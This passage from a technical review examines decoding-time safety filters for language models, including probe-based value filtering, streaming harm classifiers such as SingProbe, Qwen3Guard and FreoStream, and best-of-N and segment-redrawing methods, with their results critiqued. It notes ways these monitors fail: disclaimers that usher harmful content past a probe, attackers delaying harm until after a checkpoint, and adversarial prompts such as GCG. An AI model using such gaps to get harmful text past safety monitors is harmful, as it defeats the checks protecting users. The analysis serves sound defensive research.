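Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value with a probe, a small three-layer network that takes the base model's hidden state (its internal activations) after each token as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, with 24 sampled responses per prompt for HH-RLHF and 16 for the other two datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge labelled each finished response as safe or unsafe, and every token in it got that label, as in FUDGE.

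Unsafe responses were rare, so the training loss gives them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3, which distorts the estimates. With these weights and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the probe would minimise its loss by outputting 0.79 for a prefix with a true value of 0.9. The actual loss also emphasises hard examples, which pulls outputs further towards the middle. Another term penalises large changes in score between neighbouring tokens. This makes the scores steadier but may also delay their change when a response turns harmful within a single sentence.

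A threshold of 0.5 on the probe's output therefore does not mean a 50% chance of a safe ending, and the safety floor and the false-intervention bound are not guaranteed to hold.

### Calibrating the threshold

Einbinder and colleagues recover a guarantee by choosing the threshold $c$ from data. They collect about 1,000 held-out base-model responses and keep the safe ones, about 860 for HH-RLHF. For each, they record the probe's lowest estimate at any token. The filter would have intervened on a response exactly when this minimum is below $c$. To limit false interventions to $\alpha=5\%$, they set $c$ at the 43rd-lowest minimum, so 42 of the 860 safe responses would have triggered the filter.

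The guarantee comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), a general method for choosing cutoffs from held-out data. It requires that raising the threshold can only add interventions, which is true here. It also requires the calibration responses and the new safe response to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. In the version of the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the limit applies on average over both the calibration data and the new case, so the rate for one topic or kind of user can be well above 5%. Prompts from attackers trying to get around the filter may not satisfy exchangeability.

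**The guarantee limits false interventions but not missed harm.** The threshold is calibrated only on safe responses, and the guarantee holds for any probe, even a useless one. If a broken probe returned 0.7 for every prefix, the calibrated threshold would be 0.7 and the filter would never intervene, so it would make no false interventions but miss every harmful response. A better probe allows a higher threshold for the same $\alpha$, but the theorem does not establish how much harm that prevents.

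The experiments show how much this matters. Without steering, 84% of responses were harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails. With up to 40 candidates per token, the filter gave these results:

| Limit on false interventions ($\alpha$) | HH-RLHF: harmless (%) | HH-RLHF: unchanged (%) | BeaverTails: harmless (%) | BeaverTails: unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
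| 25% | 89.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 69.2 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 44.2 | 90.0 | 48.2 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 31.4 | 92.5 | 31.0 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 12.8 | 95.0 | 15.0 |

At the strictest limit, the filter did not measurably change safety (the standard errors are about 2.5 percentage points). Safety clearly improved only at settings that permit changes to a large share of safe responses.

The first row also suggests that the filter intervened in most of the responses that would have ended unsafely. On HH-RLHF, about 17 of every 100 responses changed. Only about 4 of these can be false interventions, since 5% of roughly 86 safe responses is 4.3. The other 12 or 13 must come from the 14 or so that would have ended unsafely. Yet the share of harmless responses did not rise, so most of the altered responses probably still ended in harm. A low threshold allows this because a replacement token only has to score slightly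 above it.

A released probe for the same Mistral model has the same weakness. Its model card, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, posted from the account of one of the method's authors (HenDav), reports that the calibrated threshold "barely intervenes" and leaves the unsafe rate close to the base model's. The probe estimates the probability of harm, so lower thresholds are stricter. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, the unsafe rate on 2,178 new prompts fell from 46.2% to 35.9%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.532 to 0.466.

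### Redrawing tokens, and what happens when none passes

The software draws one token from the base model, scores the extended prefix, and keeps the token if the estimate is at least $c$. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. This avoids scoring the whole vocabulary, and a token that passes is an exact sample from the filtered distribution for the estimated values. If all 40 fail, the software uses the candidate with the highest estimate, even though its estimate is below $c$.

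A fallback can occur even when an acceptable token exists, because that token may be too improbable to appear in 40 draws. With exact values, this is unlikely when the response's value is well above the threshold. For example, at a value of 0.9 and $c=0.5$, the averaging rule implies that passing tokens have a combined probability of at least 0.8. When the value is just above the threshold, their combined probability can be tiny.

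Fallback rates stayed below 10% except on HH-RLHF at $\alpha=85\%$, where the rate was 70.0% with 10 candidates and 71.5% with 80. Since drawing eight times as many candidates didn't lower the rate, almost no token probably passed the threshold, either because the prompt's value was already below such a high threshold or because the estimates broke the averaging rule.

### Comparison with other steering methods

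Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The last two contain questions and answers with safety labels. They compared the filter with ordinary decoding, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which rejects and redraws low-scoring candidates. All the steering methods used the same probe, so the comparison tests the steering rules and not the original scorers. ARGS therefore ran without its usual reward model. Controlled decoding reweighted a sample of 40 tokens at a time.

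The filter's responses stayed closest to the base model's on all three datasets. At a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods and sometimes more helpful, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness judge was instructed to count compliance with harmful requests as helpful, so turning a dangerous answer into a refusal lowers the helpfulness score.

The safety results also depend on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both labelled the probe's training data and judged the final responses. Any harm it fails to flag would be missing from both the training labels and the safety results. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 91.4% of them.

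### How well the probe predicts from each part of a response

Einbinder and colleagues also averaged the probe's scores over each quarter of a response and checked how well these averages predicted the final label, using ROC-AUC, recall and expected calibration error. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random safe response gets a better score than a random unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall here is the share of unsafe responses that the probe identifies with a cutoff of 0.5. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

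| Dataset | Measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HH-RLHF | Recall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HH-RLHF | Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| BeaverTails | ROC-AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| BeaverTails | Recall | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| BeaverTails | Calibration error | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
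| PKU-SafeRLHF | ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Recall | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Calibration error | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Much of the high ROC-AUC in the first quarter may come from the prompt, which would make it weaker evidence for early prediction. If the base model nearly always answers some questions harmfully and others safely, a probe can rank the responses well without predicting anything from their text. Comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt would remove this effect, but the published figures do not include that comparison.

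It's also odd that the scores hardly improve. If harm were often undecided early on, prediction should get clearly better as the response unfolds. In these datasets, the prompt or the first few sentences probably determined most of the outcome.

The BeaverTails results show that the probe can miss harm that has already appeared. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 1,000 responses, 115 of them unsafe. On those numbers, the probe identified 61 of the unsafe responses from the first quarter, 82 from the second and only 68 from the last. Most of the harmful text should have been present by then, so uncertainty about the rest of the response can't explain many of the 47 misses. These recall figures are not the filter's detection rates, because the filter uses single tokens and a calibrated threshold.

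On HH-RLHF, the ROC-AUC also varied with response length, from 0.985 for responses under 484 characters to between 0.90 and 0.92 for longer ones. Even the longest responses had only about 2,000 characters, so these tests don't cover long documents that turn harmful only after a few pages.

A probe that classifies responses well can still fail to steer if it was trained on hidden states computed as the model read finished text in one pass. According to HenDav, these states differ slightly from those the model computes while generating text. The released probe was therefore trained on states recorded during generation.

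### Adding noise to the estimates

A threshold may handle estimation errors better than reweighting. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold $c$, while any error changes the weights in controlled decoding. If no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, the error can shift the next-token distribution of controlled decoding by at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ in total variation distance, which is 0.46 for $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. The filter does better when most values are far from $c$ and can do worse when many are close to it.

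Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the probe's output at every step. The noise level is a multiple of the normal variation of the scores within a response. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses, with standard errors of about 2 to 3 points:

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
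| HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Controlled decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | Filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails | Controlled decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter had the higher percentage in 14 of 15 settings, but it was also ahead without noise, and it did not lose less than controlled decoding as the noise grew. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its percentage fell by 6 points between no noise and the highest level, while controlled decoding ended where it started. Controlled decoding used $\lambda=0.2$, where a token with a value of 1 gains at most 22% over a token with a value of 0, so there was little steering for noise to disrupt.

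This random noise is also easier to handle than the errors that matter for late harm. If it lets a bad token through, the filter checks again at the next token and may still catch the problem. But a probe that fails to detect a dangerous line of text makes the same mistake at every token.

### When the filter makes a safe response harmful

In three of the sample responses that Einbinder and colleagues publish, the base model's response was safe and the filtered one was not. The prompts asked about an incendiary weapon, drug equipment and emotional manipulation. In the weapon example, both versions began with the same refusal to support such devices. The base model then suggested legal alternatives. When the filter rejected one of the base model's tokens, the new continuation added a second disclaimer, described the information as educational, and began to describe the device. In the other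 two examples, the filtered response similarly made a disapproving or protective remark before giving the harmful content. The drug example came from the strictest setting, $\alpha=5\%$.

Disclaimers may mislead the probe because they appear in many safe responses. If the probe has learned to associate them with safe endings, it will give a high estimate to a token that leads into another disclaimer, even where the disclaimer introduces the harmful part. The published text does not include the token scores needed to confirm this, and a fallback could also have let the harmful tokens through.

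The same kind of intervention can also help. When asked for tips for a jewel thief, the base model wrote a disclaimer and then gave advice on stealing. The filter kept the disclaimer but replaced the rest with advice on jewellery appraisal and collecting. Three failures among a handful of chosen examples don't show how often each outcome occurs, and improvements clearly outnumbered failures at the less strict settings. But the calibration counts a false intervention the same way whether it alters a harmless phrase or turns a refusal into instructions.

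## Tests of whether harm can be predicted while the text is still safe

A safety classifier can correctly flag a response after a few sentences in three ways. In prompt reaction, the prompt is harmful, which makes a harmful response more likely whatever the opening contains. In detection, the opening already contains harm. In anticipation, the opening is harmless, but the classifier picks up signs of what is coming. Only anticipation gives a warning before late harm appears, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which of the three produced it. For example, the probe used for value-filtered decoding ranked responses about as well from their first quarter as from their last, which could be mostly prompt reaction.

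An experiment can rule out a score that only reflects the prompt by comparing different responses to the same prompt. It can rule out a score that only detects harm already in the text by using only prefixes that someone has checked and found harmless. It then has to show that prefixes with higher scores tend to have more harmful endings. Sampling several continuations of each prefix tests this better than using the single ending in a dataset.

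### Scores at the end of safe prefixes

The most direct test is in the *SingProbe Technical Report*. SingProbe is a network of about 5 million parameters that reads hidden states from three layers of a base model, here the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.0-flash. At every token it outputs several scores, including one for how unsafe the response is. The Sing Team recorded this score at the last token of each of the 500 safe prefixes described earlier, before sampling the eight rollouts. They then grouped the prefixes by score.

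About 2% of rollouts ended unsafely in the lowest band. The rate rose through 8%, 14%, 16% and 20% to 43% in the highest band. The average was 12%. If the prefixes were correctly labeled as safe, detection of harm already in the text can't explain this trend.

Reaction to the prompt could still explain why the score rises with the share of unsafe rollouts. The base model's hidden state at the end of a prefix contains information about the question as well as the answer, and SingProbe computes a separate score for the user's intent from the same hidden states. Because the test pools prefixes from many different questions, a score that measured only how dangerous the question was would also rise with the share of unsafe rollouts. One could check whether the response score still predicts the ending among prefixes with similar intent scores.

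Even in the highest band, 57% of rollouts ended safely, so stopping every response there would cause about 1.3 false interventions for each harmful response stopped. This rule would be much better than stopping prefixes at random, which would cause about 7, but it would still be a poor rule for blocking text.

The 43% is also an average, so harm may be uncertain for every prefix in the band, or some prefixes may nearly always lead to harm and the others almost never. In the second case, a better probe could separate them. The band averages don't distinguish these cases, but the Sing Team's data, with eight rollouts per prefix, could.

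### Branches from the same prefix

The Sing Team's second experiment comes closer to holding the prompt fixed. The team chose 16 of the prompt-and-prefix pairs for which three to five of the eight rollouts had been unsafe. From each pair they sampled 24 distinct chunks of 64 tokens, recorded the score at the end of each chunk, and generated eight continuations from there. This gave 384 branches and 3,072 judged rollouts. They then simulated pruning by discarding the highest-scoring branches and measuring the unsafe rate among the rest.

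| Share of branches discarded | Random choice: unsafe (%) | By SingProbe score: unsafe (%) | By observed outcome: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76 | 53 | 53 |
| 90% | about 76 | 22 | near 0 |

If the branches were unsafe 76% of the time overall and the retained half was unsafe 53% of the time, the discarded half must have been unsafe about 99% of the time. A reaction to the prompt can hardly explain that, since each of the 16 prompts had produced at least three safe continuations out of eight.

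Detection is a more likely explanation here. Sixty-four tokens are roughly 50 words, enough for a response to begin giving instructions. The safety labels covered only the original prefixes, not the new chunks. Given the 99% unsafe rate, many of the discarded branches had probably turned harmful already or were about to.

The 76% is higher than expected. The 16 starting points had unsafe rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, and by the averaging rule for exact values, sampling another chunk should leave the expected risk unchanged. The way the starting points were selected is unlikely to explain the rise, because chance there should have had the opposite effect. Most prefixes in the pool had low risk, so the true risk of a prefix with four unsafe rollouts out of eight was probably below 50%, and fresh samples should be unsafe less often. One possible cause is the requirement that the chunks be distinct.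 Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so removing duplicates would remove more safe branches than harmful ones. If so, the experiment tests how well the probe ranks branches but not how much pruning would help in ordinary generation.

The comparison in the last column selects branches by the same eight outcomes that then measure its success, so chance makes it look better than it could be in practice. Even so, the gap at 90% is large. More than a fifth of the continuations from the branches that SingProbe scored as safest still turned harmful. These branches are the most relevant to late harm because the probe detected the least sign of harm in them after 64 tokens.

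In the test on safe prefixes, the score can't be detecting harm already in the text, but it could still be reacting to the prompt. The branching test largely rules out a reaction to the prompt, but some of its chunks may already be harmful. With the existing data, someone could judge the 384 chunks for harm, keep only the harmless ones, and check whether the score still predicts the outcome among chunks that continue the same prefix.

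### A benchmark that rewards silence

The Sing Team also built SingStreamBench, a set of 210 manually verified examples, with a larger version of 2,428. To find where harm begins, a language model read each response one sentence at a time, always together with everything before it, and marked the first sentence that made the text unsafe. The examples fall into six groups:

- ordinary questions and answers
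- harmful questions followed by a refusal
- safe prefixes with a safe continuation
- harmless background or a disclaimer, followed by an unsafe answer
- questions with added background text, followed by an unsafe answer
- several questions at once, of which one is harmful

A classifier that responds only to the question will wrongly flag the refusals, and one that treats a disclaimer or a sensitive topic as a sign of harm will wrongly flag the safe continuations.

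The main measure is token-level AUC, the probability that a random token from the unsafe part of a response scores higher than a random token from safe text. On the verified examples, SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash reached 0.960, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, a separate guard model that reads the text as it appears, reached 0.868 in its strict setting.

This measure penalises anticipation because it counts every token before the unsafe sentence as safe. A score that rises two sentences early loses points even if the rise was justified. Anticipation is also hardly possible in the examples with added background. A model wrote the background separately and the Sing Team placed it in front of an existing unsafe answer, so the added text contains little information about the ending that the question doesn't already contain.

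Token-level AUC also barely reflects how late a detector reacts. Suppose each response has 300 unsafe tokens, and a detector scores the first 20 no differently from safe text but perfectly separates the rest. Its AUC is still about 0.97, yet those 20 tokens may be enough to reveal the name and quantity of a reagent.

A medical version, SingProbe-Med, comes closer to measuring how early a warning arrives. It monitors AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model, for errors such as wrong doses. One of its four signals estimates whether a recognisable error will appear within the next 32 tokens. Harmful intent in the question is unlikely to help predict these errors, though the question's difficulty might.

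Among responses that contained such an error, 55% of the signals' first activations came at or before the point where the error became recognisable. This is an upper limit on anticipation, because it includes activations exactly at the error and others so early that they may have been unrelated to it. With thresholds set to allow activation in at most 10% of harmless responses, the signals detected 52% of harmful ones, and this fell to 12% when the limit was 1%.

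When SingProbe-Med activates, it lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a copy of the model trained to make medical errors. This turned 12.6% of erroneous responses into safe ones and 1.8% of safe responses into erroneous or doubtful ones.

### Classifiers that read the first third

A more common test is to cut finished responses short and measure how much accuracy a classifier loses. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A language model judged 3.66% of the 41,944 responses harmful. The team fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete responses and tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each response.

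The reported metric is AUPRC, which averages precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036 on this data. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on full responses.

Four of the five classifiers achieved an AUPRC of 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, or 55% to 72% of their AUPRC on the full response. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most accurate of the five, scored only 0.05 from the prompt alone. Its AUPRC rose to about 0.78 at 30% of the response and 0.885 at the end, so its accuracy can't come just from reacting to the prompt. The prompt alone also doesn't determine whether a response is harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven.

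The design does not rule out that the classifiers were detecting harm already in the text, because nobody checked whether the first 30% of each response was harmless. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their idea with a question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model opens by refusing, and the other opens with "Sure!" and goes straight to the first step. Recognising that kind of compliance is useful, and doing so from the first few words may count as prediction, but the predicted harm is only a sentence away. For four of the classifiers, most of the benefit of reading the response came from its first 10%, which is consistent with recognising early compliance. Predicting harm is a different problem when a response spends three paragraphs on harmless chemistry before giving a synthesis route.

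The percentages also depend on the response's final length, which a live monitor does not have. The study did not run a monitor that stops responses, and it notes that an attacker could start with a harmless preamble or delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint.

### Forecasting from the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the earliest forecast, using only the hidden states after the first generated token. One token can hardly contain harmful content, so this design almost rules out the possibility that the method is detecting harm that is already in the text.

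The method trains a linear classifier for each layer of the base model, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights towards zero. It keeps the activations with the largest weights, averages those that behave alike across the training data, and feeds the result to a small neural network. In one test this reduced 92,160 activations to 648 numbers. Three language models judged the complete responses, and only unanimous verdicts counted.

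On HarmEval, a set of harmful requests, the method predicted the outcome for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 79% accuracy. Always answering "safe" would give about 63%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99% on HarmEval and 98% on CatQA, a similar benchmark, but the model produced only nine responses unanimously judged harmful on each. The published accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with the method correctly identifying only one harmful response in each test set.

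The main alternative explanation is that the classifier is reacting to the prompt. Wang and colleagues applied their first-token classifier to the hidden state just before the first token, where it was less accurate, and concluded that the first token adds information. But they did not retrain the classifier for that position. Hidden states there may represent the same information differently, which could explain the drop in accuracy. The right comparison would be a classifier trained on the prompt alone.

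Their error analysis includes false alarms in which a sensitive prompt led to a safe or evasive answer, as prompt reaction would predict. It also includes harmful responses that the method missed because disclaimers or warnings surrounded the dangerous content. Such responses often open reassuringly, as is also typical of late harm.

In a small resampling test that kept the prompt the same, Wang and colleagues took 25 HarmEval prompts that had drawn harmful responses and redrew the first token when its predicted risk was high. They found a low-risk first token in 21 cases, and 17 of the final responses were safe. But Llama answers many such prompts safely on some attempts, so generating new responses without using the risk score would also have produced some safe ones. The test didn't include that comparison, so it can't show how much the score contributed.

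They also edited the hidden states after the first token. Moving them away from the direction associated with harm lowered the harmful rate from 79.3% to 70.0%. A random edit lowered it to 74.4%, so perhaps half of the effect was specific to that direction.

### Stopping after 18% of the text

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a Streaming Content Monitor to judge whether each token is harmful and stop the response after a set number of harmful tokens, between 1 and 10. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average, with accuracy close to that of classifiers given the full response.

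The monitor mostly detects harm that has already appeared. In the FineHarm dataset, a harmful response to a harmful prompt has about 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. An average response of this kind has nearly two harmful sentences by the 18% mark, which is why the monitor can stop it early.

FineHarm does show how misleading prompt reaction can be. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, all but 160 answer harmful prompts. A rule that ignores the response and flags every answer to a harmful prompt would therefore find nearly all of them, at the cost of many false alarms. The table compares this rule, calculated from the composition of the dataset, with two of the models that Li and colleagues tested:

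| Classifier | Harmful responses found (%) | Flags that are correct (%) | Safe responses left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads only the prompt's label | 98.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on full responses and applied to prefixes | 98.4 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.7 |

The ordinary classifier's results are almost the same as the rule's. This may be partly coincidence, since smaller versions did better, but it is what one would expect if the classifier received a harmful question with a few words of answer and flagged the text because of the question. The same kind of classifier did not have this problem on complete responses, where 92% of its flags were correct. The monitor clearly does more than react to the prompt, so training on partial text helped, though mainly by teaching the model to hold off flagging until harmful content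 appears.

### Labels that teach a classifier to wait

Whether a classifier learns to anticipate harm depends largely on how its developers label the safe beginning of a harmful response. Giving every prefix the label of the finished response, as in FUDGE, encourages the classifier to anticipate harm, but in skewed datasets it also encourages the classifier to react to the prompt. Most streaming classifiers use labels that weaken both tendencies.

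FineHarm labels individual words by having a language model label each sentence, then counting every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. A safe sentence counts as safe even if the next one is dangerous, so the labels train the monitor not to anticipate harm in later sentences. They do train it to anticipate harm later in the same sentence, because the first noun in a harmful sentence is labeled harmful before the harm is apparent.

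Li and colleagues try to add information about later text by using a second classifier during training that judges the whole response. If this classifier predicts harm, an added loss term requires at least one token to have a high score. Any token can meet this requirement, so a high score on the last harmful word satisfies it as well as a high score on a token in the first sentence.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a labeling method that starts by predicting harm. For each prefix of a training response, the developers sample continuations and check whether the share judged unsafe or controversial exceeds a threshold. A language model must then confirm that the content is unsafe at that point. The first token that passes both checks gets the unsafe label, along with every token after it. The bomb sentence would therefore stay labeled safe if this second check found the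 words so far harmless. The confirmation step thus removes the cases where the sampled continuations predicted harm that was not yet in the text.

Kavumba and colleagues train their filter on averaged rollout scores, without such a veto. Replacing the average with the score of the most harmful rollout made the filter react in time to 95.1% of unsafe responses instead of 92.6%, but raised false alarms on safe responses from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the score of the least harmful rollout lowered timely reactions to 82.5%. These figures are weak evidence about harm that appears late in a response, because in 91% of the 813 test responses the unsafe sentence was the first one, and a reaction by the end of that sentence counted as timely.

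### Weighting the tokens that already look harmful

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's classifiers, avoids the cost of rollouts by labelling only the whole exchange and letting the classifier's current scores decide which tokens matter in training. SingProbe uses a variant of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}(p_t,z),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\beta p_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\beta p_s/\tau}}.$$

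Here $p_t$ is the predicted risk at token $t$, and $z$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no labels. A small temperature $\tau$ concentrates training on the highest-scoring tokens. SingProbe adds the factor $\beta$, which stays near 0 while all scores are similar and rises to at most 1 as they spread out. This keeps random differences early in training from getting large weights.

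In a harmful response, the benign opening scores low and gets little weight, so the label "harmful" barely affects its score. In a safe response, nothing scores high, so the same opening gets a normal share of the weight and the label "safe" lowers its score.

This effect can be strong. Suppose an opening makes up half of every response it begins, and half of those responses turn out to be harmful. The second halves score 0.95 when harmful and close to 0 when safe. With equal weights, the opening's score would settle at 0.5, its true risk. With $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.25$, and with the weights held constant in each training update, it settles at about 0.05. An opening that leads to harm 90% of the time settles at about 0.74.

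Riskier openings still score higher, so the score can rank them. But it is no longer a probability, and an opening whose outcome is undecided scores almost as low as a harmless one. This could be why the Sing Team's scores at the end of safe openings still rose with the risk, even though the training discourages early alarms.

The Sing Team trained probes with different losses on the same data and base model:

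| Loss | Response AUC, 210 examples | Token AUC, 210 examples | Token AUC, 2,428 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| As in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

Weighting clearly improves the localisation of harm, while the added factor $\beta$ makes little difference. But token AUC is higher when a probe gives low scores before harm appears, so the lower token AUC of the equally weighted probe does not mean it is worse at predicting harm. Running the rollout test on all three probes would show whether weighting removes useful early warnings along with false alarms.

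### Predicting the future to cancel an alarm

A forecast can also be used to cancel a false alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a guard model that flags single tokens and often flags phrases such as "how to overdose" in text about prevention. When it raises an alarm, a second model summarises how the response will probably continue, reasons about the result and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both models classify it as unsafe.

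With GPT-4o as the base model, this reduced the average rate of wrongly blocked responses on four benchmarks from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attacks barely changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%. The comparison removed the forecast and the reasoning together, so a second model that reasoned about the existing text without predicting anything might have done as well. Because the second model runs only after an alarm, it can't catch harm that the first one misses.

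## Rejecting and redrawing: best-of-N, early pruning and segment sampling

A steering system can avoid forecasting harm by waiting until the response is finished. In rejection sampling, the base model writes a complete response and a judge reads it. If the judge finds it safe, the software shows it to the user; otherwise, the software discards it and draws another. This method catches harm anywhere in the response, even in the last sentence, as long as the judge recognizes it.

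### What it costs to wait

Each draft passes with probability $V_0$, the value of the prompt, so the method needs $1/V_0$ full drafts on average. That is 1.1 drafts if 90% of responses are safe and 100 drafts if 1% are. In the second case, 100 drafts contain no safe response 37% of the time, and it takes 299 drafts to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the judge makes no mistakes, the first draft to pass is an exact sample from the target distribution.

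Judging errors matter more when safe responses are rarer. Suppose the judge passes every safe response and one in ten unsafe responses. With $V_0=0.9$, about 1% of the responses shown to users are unsafe. With $V_0=0.1$, 47% are, because the software keeps drawing until a response passes, and that response is often a harmful one the judge wrongly passed.

Best-of-N fixes the number of drafts in advance. The base model writes $N$ complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. With an accurate safe/unsafe score and ties broken at random, the result is unsafe only if all $N$ drafts are, which happens with probability

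$$(1-V_0)^N.$$

The probability that every draft is unsafe equals the total variation distance between the method's output and the target distribution. With ten drafts, it is 0.1% if half of all responses are safe, but 90% if only 1% are.

The drafts can run in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one complete response, but the hardware has to generate all of them. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) puts practical values of $N$ at 4 to 128 and notes that matching the best fine-tuning methods may take an $N$ of 1,000 to 60,000.

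Real prompts also differ in how often the model answers them safely, so extra drafts help less than the formula suggests for an average prompt. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, tested best-of-N on Llama 2 with GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one draft and 26% with four. If every prompt had carried the same 38% risk, all four drafts would have been unsafe only 2% of the time. The model probably answered some prompts harmfully on almost every attempt, though the reward model may also have picked unsafe drafts when safe ones were available.

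### Stopping weak drafts early

Best-of-N uses much of its computation to finish drafts that it then discards. Speculative Rejection (Sun et al., 2024) stops many of these drafts early. It starts thousands of drafts on one GPU, more than the GPU's memory could hold if they were all finished. When the memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished drafts, and the software stops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones, typically half of all the drafts. The rest continue until the memory fills up again. The software returns the finished draft with the highest score.

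Early pruning only works if scores for partial text predict final scores. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a question about stealing from someone's bank account, and found a substantial correlation between the reward after 256 tokens and the final reward. The best response opened with "Never, ever do this" and scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. Another response, which began by describing how hackers usually start, scored −1.88 after 256 tokens and −0.50 at the end. Stopping every draft with a partial score below 2.92 would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best response, although nobody could have known that cutoff in advance. This question is also an easy case, since refusals and harmful answers already differ in their first few words.

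On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the method reached rewards on one GPU that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the method's responses to those of best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, and preferred best-of-3,840's responses to those of best-of-120 in 63%. These tests measured general quality and did not measure safety separately.

Early pruning can discard every safe draft when safe drafts score lower at first. Suppose 16 of 64 drafts are safe and the other 48 turn harmful near the end. The safe ones open with caveats, which the reward model scores lower than the clear, friendly explanations that open the harmful ones. The first cut removes the 32 lowest-scoring drafts, including all 16 safe ones. Best-of-64 with an accurate judge would have returned a safe response.

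An uninformative score does less damage. It amounts to cutting the same 64 drafts to 4 at random, which leaves no safe draft 31% of the time. In both cases the final judge still reads complete responses, so it can detect that every remaining draft is harmful, and the system can refuse or start again. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary between prompts. They suggest training the reward model to predict the value, which is the expected final score.

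### CARDS: redrawing one segment at a time

Another way to save work is to judge a response in pieces and redraw only the piece that fails. CARDS, short for Cascade Reward Sampling, does this with segments of varying length. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cut the text where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

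$$H_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{1:t})\log p(v\mid x,y_{1:t}).$$

When $H_t$ reaches a threshold, the current segment ends and the next token starts a new one. The threshold was 3.0 for LLaMA-7B, equivalent to an even choice among about 20 tokens, and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. The reasoning is that a model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less confident when a new idea begins. The software also ends any segment that reaches a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

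The reward model then scores the prompt together with all the text so far, including the new segment. CARDS accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_{1:t})-\tau_t}{\beta}\right)\right\},$$

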